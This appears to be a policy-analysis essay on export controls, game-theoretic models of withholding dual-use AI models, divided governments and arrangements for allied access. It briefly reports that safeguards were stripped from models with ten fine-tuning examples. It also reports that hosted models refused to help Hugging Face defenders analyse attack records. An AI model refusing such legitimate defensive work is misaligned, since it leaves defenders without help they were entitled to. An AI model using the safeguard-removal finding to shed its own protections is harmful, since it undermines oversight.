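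The most famous breach shows how cooperation can fail in an assurance game. The Japanese manufacturer Toshiba refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. Toshiba and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, then supplied machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The French government defended the French sales partly by saying that CoCom didn't work very well.

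The benefits are harder to measure. In 1978 the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within about a decade. The Pentagon had an interest in both estimates, because it wanted to show that the controls were useful and that they should be tightened. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union lagged mainly because its planned economy couldn't absorb and spread the technology it obtained. China's economy can, so a leak to China today would probably do more to close the gap.

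### Persuading the reluctant

Suppliers seldom have equal stakes. Suppose an ally values the avoided harm at 3 instead of 6. Joint withholding is then worth 1 to the ally and selling alone is worth 3, so it sells regardless of what the leading state does. The leader gains 4 from joint withholding, so it could offer the ally a reward of just over 2 to withhold and still benefit. It could also threaten a penalty of the same size.

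Multinational sanctions often begin this way. Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, used game theory, statistics and case studies to show how one state persuades, threatens and makes promises to bring in others. Her models treat different collective-action problems separately. This matters in the two-supplier game because a government that would withhold anyway needs no persuasion, one in an assurance game needs to trust the others, and one that gains most by selling alone needs a reward or a penalty.

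Martin also argued that a country leading sanctions wins more support when it visibly bears some of the cost. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped grain sales to the Soviet Union, which helped persuade European governments to impose sanctions too, according to a review of *Coercive Cooperation* (2011). After Poland declared martial law in 1981, President Reagan refused to impose a grain embargo, and the European response was weaker. He also tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and their governments told them to ignore him. An invasion is also more alarming than martial law in a country already under Soviet influence, so the grain embargo explains only part of the difference in Europe's response.

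Even willing partners may later drop their restrictions. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found that coalitions without the support of an international organisation tend to fail because members agree to sanctions and later backslide. These coalitions win fewer concessions than a single state acting alone. Organisations help mainly by reassuring members that the others will hold firm, which is what an assurance game requires. But Drezner measured only whether the target made concessions, and a state that can win those alone still can't deny a rival something that other countries sell.

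### Dutch and Japanese machines

The controls on chipmaking machines have no equivalent of CoCom. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and lets each decide what to export. The United States therefore had to negotiate separately with the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron.

CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, but the American controls began in October 2022 and the Japanese and Dutch ones did not take effect until July and September 2023. Chinese firms used such gaps to stockpile equipment. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, couldn't get ASML's most advanced machines, so it bought more machines of an older type and used them to make chips for Huawei.

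A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to the controls only "under significant duress". The Dutch face no direct military threat from China. Japan does feel threatened, but China is its largest trading partner. Both governments avoided naming China as the target, and Japan resisted extending the controls to chemicals.

The US government could pressure its allies because almost every chip factory uses American tools or software, which gives the US a legal claim over many foreign sales. It told both allies it might use its most severe trade restrictions if their companies kept supplying China. Such threats can solve a coordination failure if the ally also prefers joint withholding to open sales. In the game, an ally that values the avoided harm at less than 2 is worse off under joint withholding, so the threat only makes it accept a loss for another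 country's security.

Threats also give foreign firms a reason to stop using American parts. Lind and Mastanduno blame similar restrictions for a fall in American satellite makers' share of the world market, from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. If Martin is right that a leading state persuades others by bearing costs itself, Washington's decision in January 2026 to open the way for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China made it harder to persuade allies to give up sales of chipmaking machines, which it was still asking them to do.

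### Why the encryption controls failed

Few companies can make advanced chipmaking machines, but programmers in many countries can write encryption software. In the early and mid-1990s, the US government generally let companies export such software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all.

The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Foreign programmers could also build strong encryption from published mathematics. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its limits on exporting commercial encryption.

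By then the controls had left many foreign users of American software with weak protection, while foreign intelligence services could hire their own mathematicians. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

### Whom does withholding delay?

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the same danger for AI. A developer has a model useful for both attack and defence. A planner who cares about society as a whole chooses among four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication of the weights, immediate publication with safeguards, or immediate publication with few restrictions.

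Three groups differ in how easily they can get around restrictions on access. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal weights, train on a hosted model's answers or wait for a foreign release. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, often lack those options. Opportunistic attackers have almost none of them and use whatever is easy to get. The planner adds up the benefits of access, subtracts the harm from attacks and discounts later years. Publishing the weights also adds a one-time expected loss, because nobody can recall them.

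In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for the withheld model, and defenders take 1.43 years. Publishing the model helps only those who would otherwise still lack a substitute. The table shows the situation after one year.

| Group | Already has a substitute | Has access only because of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
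| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | almost none | almost all |

Whenever sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives those attackers an advantage. That alone doesn't decide between restriction and publication, because publication makes the biggest difference to opportunistic attackers. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers do. If defenders took eight months on average and sophisticated attackers took five years, publication would add nearly four times as much to the attackers' access as to the defenders'.

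Now suppose a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Withholding no longer affects what that state can do, and publication with safeguards is better than controlled access if

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

Here Δb is the yearly gain in ordinary benefits, Δh the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent each year, Δm the yearly increase in opportunistic misuse, ΔI the one-time loss and ρ the discount rate. If Δb, Δh and Δm are 3, 4 and 5, the net gain from publication is 2 a year. At Commey's discount rate of 35 per cent, that is worth 5.7 in total, so publication is better if ΔI is below 5.7. If Δm is above 7, withholding is better even though the hostile state loses nothing by it.

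The condition depends on the substitute being adequate for the task. In the simulated network attack that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A state with K3 therefore has a partial substitute, and withholding a better model still denies it some capability. Commey's model does not include partial substitutes.

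Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and publication with few restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities because they depend on the ranges Commey chose, and wider ranges raised the share for controlled access to 32 per cent. Controlled access was best in 25 per cent of cases when sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 13 per cent when they were fastest. Its share rose from 2.5 per cent at the lowest level of opportunistic misuse to 38 per cent at the highest. Within these ranges, the level of opportunistic misuse matters more than how quickly sophisticated attackers, such as a rival state, find substitutes.

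The model treats the speed of substitution as fixed, although it depends partly on other suppliers. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year. Suppose foreign open releases contribute 0.6 a year to that rate, and theft and independent development contribute the remaining 0.35. If foreign suppliers also withheld their models, the average wait for a substitute would rise from about one year to nearly three. A government that publishes because its rivals already have a substitute may be choosing its best option, given a coordination failure that joint restraint could have prevented.

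### Does restriction push people somewhere worse?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models can move the danger elsewhere instead of reducing it. Users who lost access would turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody monitors misuse. Gomes thinks restriction could work better if governments also offered supervised access, but prefers open models that run on chips with built-in checks. Those checks would take years to spread, because existing chips lack them and would stay in use.

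Some of the evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million in Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion makes the world less safe, since an employee may use a forbidden tool to help with a report rather than to plan an attack on a power station.

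Gomes's claim about safeguards is better supported. Researchers removed safeguards from open and closed models by training them further on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. So keeping a model's weights private doesn't protect its safeguards if the developer lets customers retrain it. But the developer of a hosted model can still monitor what customers do and close their accounts.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better example of restriction hurting a defender. The company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agent. Commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the staff ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM 5.2 on their own computers. Commey notes that nobody measured how often such refusals happen or how much difference GLM 5.2 made. A provider could also solve this problem without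 publishing a model, by giving verified defenders a version with fewer safeguards.

### The case for withholding

The strongest reason to withhold capable models is to keep them from casual attackers. A foreign intelligence service will probably get one eventually, but thousands of less skilled people may never get one unless somebody makes it easy. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Some of the hackers might have managed with another tool, but because the model was open, no provider could cut off their access.

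Publication is also irreversible, whereas a government that withholds a model can still publish it later if withholding proves a mistake. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that publishing a model would do good worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance that it would do harm worth 20. Publishing now is worth 1 on average. If a year of testing would reveal which is true and the delay does harm worth 2, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the government publishes only if the model would do good. Waiting loses much of its value if the tests reveal little or another supplier publishes an equivalent model first.

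Defenders also have to use the time gained to install protection. In Commey's baseline, a one-year head start gives a defender about a 70 per cent chance of doing so before sophisticated attackers find a substitute or the weights become public. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, the chance is 11 per cent, and a longer head start barely helps. The protection offered by a programme such as Project Glasswing therefore depends on how quickly its members, and the organisations that use their software, can repair the flaws it finds.

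Developers' incentives don't reliably lead them to the right choice about releasing a model's weights. A company that sells access to a hosted model profits from withholding the weights whether or not this makes anyone safer. A company that gains customers by publishing them may ignore the harm to other people. Governments have similar biases if they judge a model mainly by what it does for their own industry.

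### Restraint without an agreement

By November 2026, developers in both producer states were limiting access to AI that could be used for hacking. Ding and Anderson reported in Business Standard that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot AI had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. In August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. American companies had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months.

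The order of events suggests that this apparent joint withholding was not tacit cooperation, in which each side holds back because it expects the other to. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, when Chinese developers were still publishing strong models, and the US government later imposed or requested further limits for its own reasons. Tencent and Moonshot acted after their own government had proposed banning the export of certain attack tools. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its weights private, because customers who can't download a model have to pay someone to use it.

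With a small change to the game, states acting only in their own interest could produce the same result. Suppose a state that withholds alone still avoids harm worth 3, because attackers have to use a weaker model from the other supplier. Its payoff rises from −2 to 1, which is better than the 0 it gets if both sell. With g at 3, withholding is best whatever the other state does, so neither has to trust the other.

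The two governments can maintain this kind of restraint even if they distrust each other, but only over what each wants to withhold anyway. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. A government with that view may keep a hacking tool from the public but give it to its own spies. Withholding the tool in this way protects hospitals from criminals but not from a foreign state.

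It is also unclear how much the Chinese changes achieved. Ding and Anderson give no test results for the altered models, and they don't name DeepSeek among the developers that cut back. Leaving attack methods out of the training material is harder to reverse than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone who downloads the model has to supply the missing knowledge. But defenders need some of the same knowledge to find flaws in their own software.

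The motives should become clearer if one side relaxes. If an American company publishes a model with strong hacking abilities and Chinese developers keep limiting theirs, the Chinese developers are probably acting for their own reasons. If they drop their limits soon afterwards, their restraint may have depended on American restraint, although they might have decided that there was nothing left to protect.

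## Who decides for a state?

The models so far treat each government as a single player with one set of payoffs, but people within a government want different things, and companies pressure it from outside. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, suggested treating "the state" as a plural noun because its leading officials disagree about the national interest on nearly every important issue.

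### Two tables

Putnam describes diplomacy as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with ministries, legislators and companies at another, and a deal has to be acceptable at both. He calls approval at home ratification, which can be a vote in the US Senate or an agency's willingness to carry out what the leader has agreed. This applies to dictatorships too, since the people whose cooperation a leader needs don't have to be voters.

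A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain approval at home. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many advanced chips China may buy each year in return for lifting its controls on minerals. American security officials will block any deal above 300,000 chips, and Chinese developers will get Beijing to reject anything below 200,000. The two win-sets overlap between those figures. If the American officials lower their limit to 180,000, the win-sets no longer overlap and the talks fail, even if a sale of 200,000 would leave both countries better off.

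A small win-set can also be an advantage. If the American limit is 220,000, any deal must fall between 200,000 and 220,000, close to the least China would accept. Negotiators therefore have reason to exaggerate the opposition they face at home.

Putnam distinguishes between voluntary and involuntary defection. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its promise because it gains by doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In involuntary defection, the leader wants to keep the promise but can't get it approved at home. The threat of retaliation can deter voluntary defection, but it does little to prevent involuntary defection unless it also worries the people blocking the deal.

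Domestic disagreement can also help states cooperate. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to spend more to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to remove price controls on its oil. The governments kept almost all of these promises. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home.

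The national total can therefore be a poor guide to what a government does. Suppose a chip deal brings the United States a gain of 6 for companies and a loss of 4 for security, for a net gain of 2. If security officials have a veto, they block the deal even though it would benefit the country. If the companies have influence with the president, they may get a deal through even when the security loss is 9 and the country loses 3 overall.

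### Chipmakers and security officials

When the Trump administration asked for public comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). By July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had personally persuaded President Trump to allow sales of the H20 chip again, arguing that the United States was better off if China depended on American designs. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration protested in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

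Anyone who models the United States as a single player has to explain why it considered the harm from selling H20s too great in April and acceptable three months later. Lobbying is one explanation. Another is that China had restricted rare earths in the meantime, and some critics assumed that Trump wanted concessions in trade talks.

Most of the dispute, however, was over which chips to restrict. That autumn, Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, said the most advanced chips should be under export control. Treating the United States as one player therefore works better for its general policy of denying China the best chips than for any particular threshold or date.

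By November 2026 the chipmakers' position was weaker. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked it for records. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators were considering proposals to track chips and bring allies' restrictions into line.

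### Who chooses the users of a new model?

At first the developers chose who got access. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies have mixed positions on restriction. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China but sells its own models around the world. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request in June 2026, it said that it expected a broader release within weeks and did not want this to become the normal procedure (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*).

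In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House had taken over decisions about access. One said that future releases would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. A new programme called Gold Eagle, in which government and companies work together to find and fix software flaws, would reportedly put the White House in charge of approving those partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies alone decide their timing and scope.

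Both accounts could be partly true. A company may be legally free to refuse a request and still be afraid to. If refusing a request like the one OpenAI received carried a 10 per cent chance of a shutdown, a company would comply whenever doing so cost less than a tenth of what the shutdown would cost. That fear was reasonable after all of Anthropic's customers lost access in June. OpenAI said that it had told the government about its partners' participation, which shows that officials were involved but not who had the final say.

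In early August the administration presented a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. It did not plan to publish the framework, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that American allies outside the process would have to guess how it worked. This secrecy makes it hard for allies to negotiate over their place on the list, and developers who weren't at the meeting can't tell whether their next models will need review.

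Trump's own supporters disagreed about whether to restrict access. David Sacks, who had led the White House camp that favoured selling American technology abroad, had left his post by June, when he warned that restricting access to the best models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported. After Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 in July, he wrote that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States held itself back.

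Anthropic dealt with several parts of the US government that wanted different things. Two months after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies use its new models anyway, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic in June, the same month an executive order said that the United States was not creating a licensing regime for AI models. The State Department, which was recruiting allies for Pax Silica, told Combs's newspaper that protecting technology and leading a coalition were compatible.

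Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the result flip-flopping. Each office may have had a sensible reason, but a Toronto hospital that relied on Claude could not have predicted the combined effect by working out the American national interest.

### Who wrote the November rule?

When the Commerce Department's BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes such rules itself. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

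Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called BIS's attempt to distance itself unprecedented and thought it might be a sign of a breakdown in coordination, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The rule still went out in the name of BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler.

Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already disagreed in public over Megaspeed. Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted to put the company on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Trump said that Lutnick may have delayed the decision to avoid an escalation with China. If so, an agency's usual job is an unreliable guide to its position, since the department that runs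 export controls was more cautious than the Treasury, which had been pressing China to keep its side of the trade truce.

The evidence for a split over the rule itself is indirect, because BIS did not say it objected. It may only have wanted to distance itself from a rule whose legal basis was in doubt.

BIS released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi Jinping. Chinese officials could have read it as pressure before the meeting, as a sign that Trump did not value the truce, or as the work of officials he had not restrained. A government playing tit-for-tat would respond the same way to all three. If the third reading was right, retaliation would punish Trump for a rule he might have preferred to avoid, and could strengthen the officials who wanted it.

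### China's ministries and companies

Interests within China differ too. AI developers want the best chips they can get, while Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain when those developers have to buy domestic chips. Developers also want foreign users, but security officials worry about what those users might learn.

The H20 shows how an argument that works at home can fail abroad. After Washington allowed the sales, Lutnick defended them on American television by saying they would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. This answered American critics who feared the chips would make China stronger. According to Phenomenal World, it also angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. The remark can't fully explain the ban, because the ban also helped Chinese chipmakers.

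In October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce announced broad controls on rare earths. Phenomenal World notes that these could harm Chinese commercial interests, so Chinese exporters had a reason to dislike them. The ministry later consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and its October 2026 draft exempted online services and open releases. This suggests that developers had some influence or that officials anticipated their objections.

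The internet regulator and the Ministry of Commerce may have been carrying out one plan agreed by China's leaders, and none of this shows that the ministries disagreed. But Chinese officials rarely argue in public as Lutnick and Bessent did, so outsiders can easily mistake a lack of visible conflict for unity. American officials who treat every Chinese measure as part of a single strategy may be making the same mistake as Chinese officials who see a plan behind every American measure.

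### Thirteen simulated actors

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, to simulate how 13 actors might respond to the American chip controls of 2022. The actors included the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese developers and chip factories, Taiwan, the EU and India. Each had a profile based on public records.

In the first exercise, the actors spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another. They divided by interest more than by nationality. The two American political actors wanted to expand the controls, while commercial actors on both sides wanted looser thresholds. The simulated Chinese government preferred to keep the controls because they justified its drive for self-reliance. Taiwan also wanted to keep them because they protected the importance of its factories. Only one of 370 moves with DeepSeek, and 13 of 390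 with Qwen, changed an actor's position.

The second exercise let the actors make joint commitments, such as building a factory or setting up a fund. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor, even though companies in the two countries had wanted similar changes to the controls. When Le and colleagues told each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both countries. The resulting deals covered weaker chips that both sides could verify, research on older chip technology, and market access in return for an end to retaliation, but they excluded the most advanced chips.

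These are language models playing roles, so their choices are not evidence of how governments act. Le and colleagues call the contrast between the two sets of coalitions "a property of the instruction". Both models were also trained on text written up to about 2024, so they may have been repeating what they had read about the real aftermath of the controls. In the wider benchmark, a single model that considered all the actors together predicted whom a policy would help or harm more accurately than separate models that each played one actor, even after the separate models had three rounds of discussion.

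The simulation is more useful as a source of questions. Companies in rival countries can want the same policy but be unable to make a deal, because only their governments can change the rules. Researchers could check whether American chipmakers and Chinese developers have ever lobbied for the same threshold at the same time, and whether their lobbying had any effect.

### What a divided government's promise is worth

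In the repeated game described earlier, joint openness gives each country 2 a year. In this version, China values a payoff next year at 95 per cent of the same payoff this year, and the American government currently wants to keep the deal. Each year, though, there is some chance that opponents in Washington take control of the policy and restrict access without warning. China then gets −3 if it has opened and 0 if it has restricted. Once either side restricts, both do so in every later year.

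| Yearly chance of an American reversal | Value to China of opening | Value to China of restricting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 5 |
| 10% | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 4 |
| 25% | 2.6 | 3.8 |

A 10 per cent chance of reversal removes about three-quarters of the value of openness. Above roughly 20 per cent, China does better to restrict first, even though joint openness would still benefit both countries and neither has become less patient. The example treats a reversal as permanent, whereas the June controls lasted 18 days. If openness could resume after a reversal, China could tolerate a higher risk.

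The number of offices that can end access matters as much as how often they disagree. If any one of four offices can cut a customer off, and each independently does so in 10 per cent of years, the customer has a 34 per cent chance of losing access each year. If all four had to agree, the chance would be one in ten thousand. American practice in 2026 was closer to the first case, since one letter from the Commerce Secretary was enough to impose the June controls. The ally that had to rebuild its hospitals around a foreign model before getting any benefit would not start if it faced a 34 per cent risk of losing access during a year of preparation.

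A published rule doesn't remove this uncertainty if officials can stop applying it. BIS promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule but formally rescinded it only 18 months later, in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. Until then, companies had to plan around a rule that had not been repealed.

Disagreement within a state can also protect access. Objections from Congress, security professionals and Anthropic may have helped end the June controls, though Anthropic had also added a new safeguard by then. A more united government might have kept the controls longer.

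The research firm Gartner said the June directive was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and probably not the last, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Customers who expect more blocks will pay less for access or keep a substitute ready. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. But he thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. If he is right, unreliable access hurts American developers with foreign customers much more than it hurts the officials who cause it.

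## What arrangements could keep access open?

A government will keep a promise of access only if doing so still serves its interests when something goes wrong. Some arrangements make this more likely by reducing the risks of access or by making a cut-off more damaging to the state that orders it. Others are designed for when cut-offs happen, and give customers time to prepare.

### Guarantees for allies

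Woodward and Rogoyski urge dependent states to seek standing assurances like those governments negotiate for energy supplies. They want published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies when a supplier breaks its commitments.

A notice period reduces how much a customer loses if its access ends. The ally in the earlier example had to spend 2 on rebuilding its tax office and hospitals around a foreign model, and would not begin if it saw more than a one-in-five chance of losing the model before getting any benefit. If notice let it carry half of that work over to another model, it could accept a risk of up to one in three.

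Published criteria for cutting off access let customers recognise a broken promise. The first American letter to Anthropic in June gave no reason, so customers abroad couldn't tell whether the US government feared a dangerous fault or wanted an advantage. If the rules allowed a cut-off only for a demonstrated fault, a cut-off without one would show every customer that the promise had been broken, and the supplier would lose future sales.

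These two guarantees would probably have changed little in June, because the government believed it faced an emergency. Suppose a newly discovered flaw exposes the supplier to expected harm of 5 a month, and breaking its promise would cost it 4 in lost sales. The supplier will cut access at once rather than give a month's notice. A workable guarantee therefore needs an exception for emergencies, which a government could abuse. To limit abuse, allies could ask that the exception expire after two weeks unless the supplier shows them its evidence.

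Shared security standards address a supplier's fear of leaks by making leaks less likely. In the earlier model of allied access, the supplier refuses access when the chance of a leak is 10 per cent and grants it when the chance is below 4 per cent. If the ally spends 1 a year on vetting staff and guarding accounts, and this lowers the chance to 3 per cent, the supplier gains 0.5 by giving access and the ally gains 5. The ally might later save money by letting its security slip. But if it loses a year's access whenever inspectors find a lapse, it does better to keep to the standard as long as inspectors would find more than one in five lapses. An ally's standards can't repair a fault in the AI model itself, which was the reported problem with Fable 5.

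Allied defenders have a better claim to continued access than the allied public does, because their work also protects the supplier. Suppose that giving access to a short list of vetted defenders brings the supplier 0.5 in revenue and 1 in avoided attacks, but carries a 1 per cent chance of a leak that would do 50 in damage. The expected loss from a leak is 0.5, so the supplier gains 1 overall, even if it shuts out everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to build vetted-access schemes for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders, and cite a 2025 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on how they could work. The weak point is who controls the list, and in June the American government kept that control for itself.

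### What hosting at home would change

Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to run models in data centres in their own country where they can. But the location of the servers matters less than who can switch them off, which also applies to Austria's suggestion that the EU might host Anthropic. In June, businesses that used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access along with everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms.

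An Austrian operator that held the weights could keep the model running. The American government could still declare this illegal, punish the operator and withhold later versions, so Austria would be defying its supplier to keep an increasingly outdated model. The supplier also takes a larger risk, because it can't recall stolen weights the way it can close a stolen account. If it would lose 100 instead of 50 from a theft of the weights, it will agree only when the chance of theft is below 2 per cent.

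| Arrangement | What the supplier could still do |
|---|---|
| Published criteria and notice | Cut access after the notice period, or declare an emergency |
| Priority list for defenders | Remove names from the list |
| Shared security standards | Cut access at any time, though with less reason to |
| Developer-run servers in the allied country | Order the developer to switch them off |
| Weights held by an allied operator | Forbid their use and withhold updates |

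An ally is best protected against a cut-off if its own operators hold a copy of the supplier's newest model, but the supplier has most reason to refuse this arrangement because the copy could be stolen. The supplier might let them hold last year's model instead. A thief would gain less from it, since rivals probably have something similar by then, and the ally would still be able to keep essential services running after a cut-off.

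### Clubs

Agreements between one supplier and one ally leave other countries to negotiate alone. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries that regulate their AI developers properly. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal borrows from international bodies for aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

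The club addresses a prisoner's dilemma over safety rules. In an example with ten equal countries, each gains 1 a year from trade in chips and AI products with each of the others. A country that follows the rules loses 4 and gives every country, including itself, a safety benefit worth 1. If all ten follow the rules, each loses 4 and gains 10. But a country gets back only 1 of the 4 it loses by complying, so each would rather leave the effort to the others.

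Suppose certified countries trade only with one another. The table shows what a country gets by joining, including its own safety gain and the cost of the rules. It omits the safety gains from other members' compliance, since the country gets those whether or not it joins.

| Existing members | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
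| 9 | 6 | 0 |

Once the club has seven members, a country will join and each member prefers to stay, because trade with the club is worth more than trade with outsiders plus the money saved by dropping the rules. The club turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a country does best by cooperating only if enough others do, so a club with too few members falls apart.

A club is easier to start with a large founder. If trade with one founder is worth 5 to every other country instead of 1, a club of five is enough to attract the rest. If a second country whose trade is worth as much stays outside, the number needed goes back up to seven. The United States could probably start such a club without China, but some countries would then have to choose between the two.

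Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that secretly kept buying from an uncertified country would risk its own trade with the whole club. Normally each state hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, states could avoid punishing a violator only by acting together.

The threat is much weaker against a producer state. If the United States broke the rules, the other members could punish it only by giving up American chips and models, which most of them need more than the United States needs their trade. A certificate also gives no right to access unless the agreement creates one. Washington could certify Canada's regulator and still cut Canada off on national security grounds. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so its rules would not apply to systems that governments build for their armies and spies.

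Clubs can also exclude the countries that most need help. A poor country may have no regulator able to inspect a large AI developer, and criminals can attack foreign networks from a country that has no certificate. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation monitor companies for governments that ask, and that it or another body share safe AI technology widely. Without that help, excluded countries would have a strong reason to rely on whatever models they could download.

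In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar club based on chips. Only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips suit such a scheme even better than nuclear goods do. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. That advantage would shrink if China learned to make leading chips, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of computing power.

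### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanged

The "NPT" and "IAEA" in Belfield's title are the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. The agency inspects their nuclear facilities.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe how that exchange came about. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that nuclear powers should not pass weapons technology to anyone else. Many other governments objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and the rest. In 1958, American intelligence had judged several of the objectors capable of building a weapon within ten years. To win the objectors over, the superpowers added a commitment to "the fullest possible exchange"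 of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this gap, since many countries also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Scholars disagree about the treaty's exchange of civilian nuclear help for a promise not to build weapons. Some studies found that countries which received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. One of these also found that countries which signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, but governments that did not want a bomb also had the least reason to refuse to sign.

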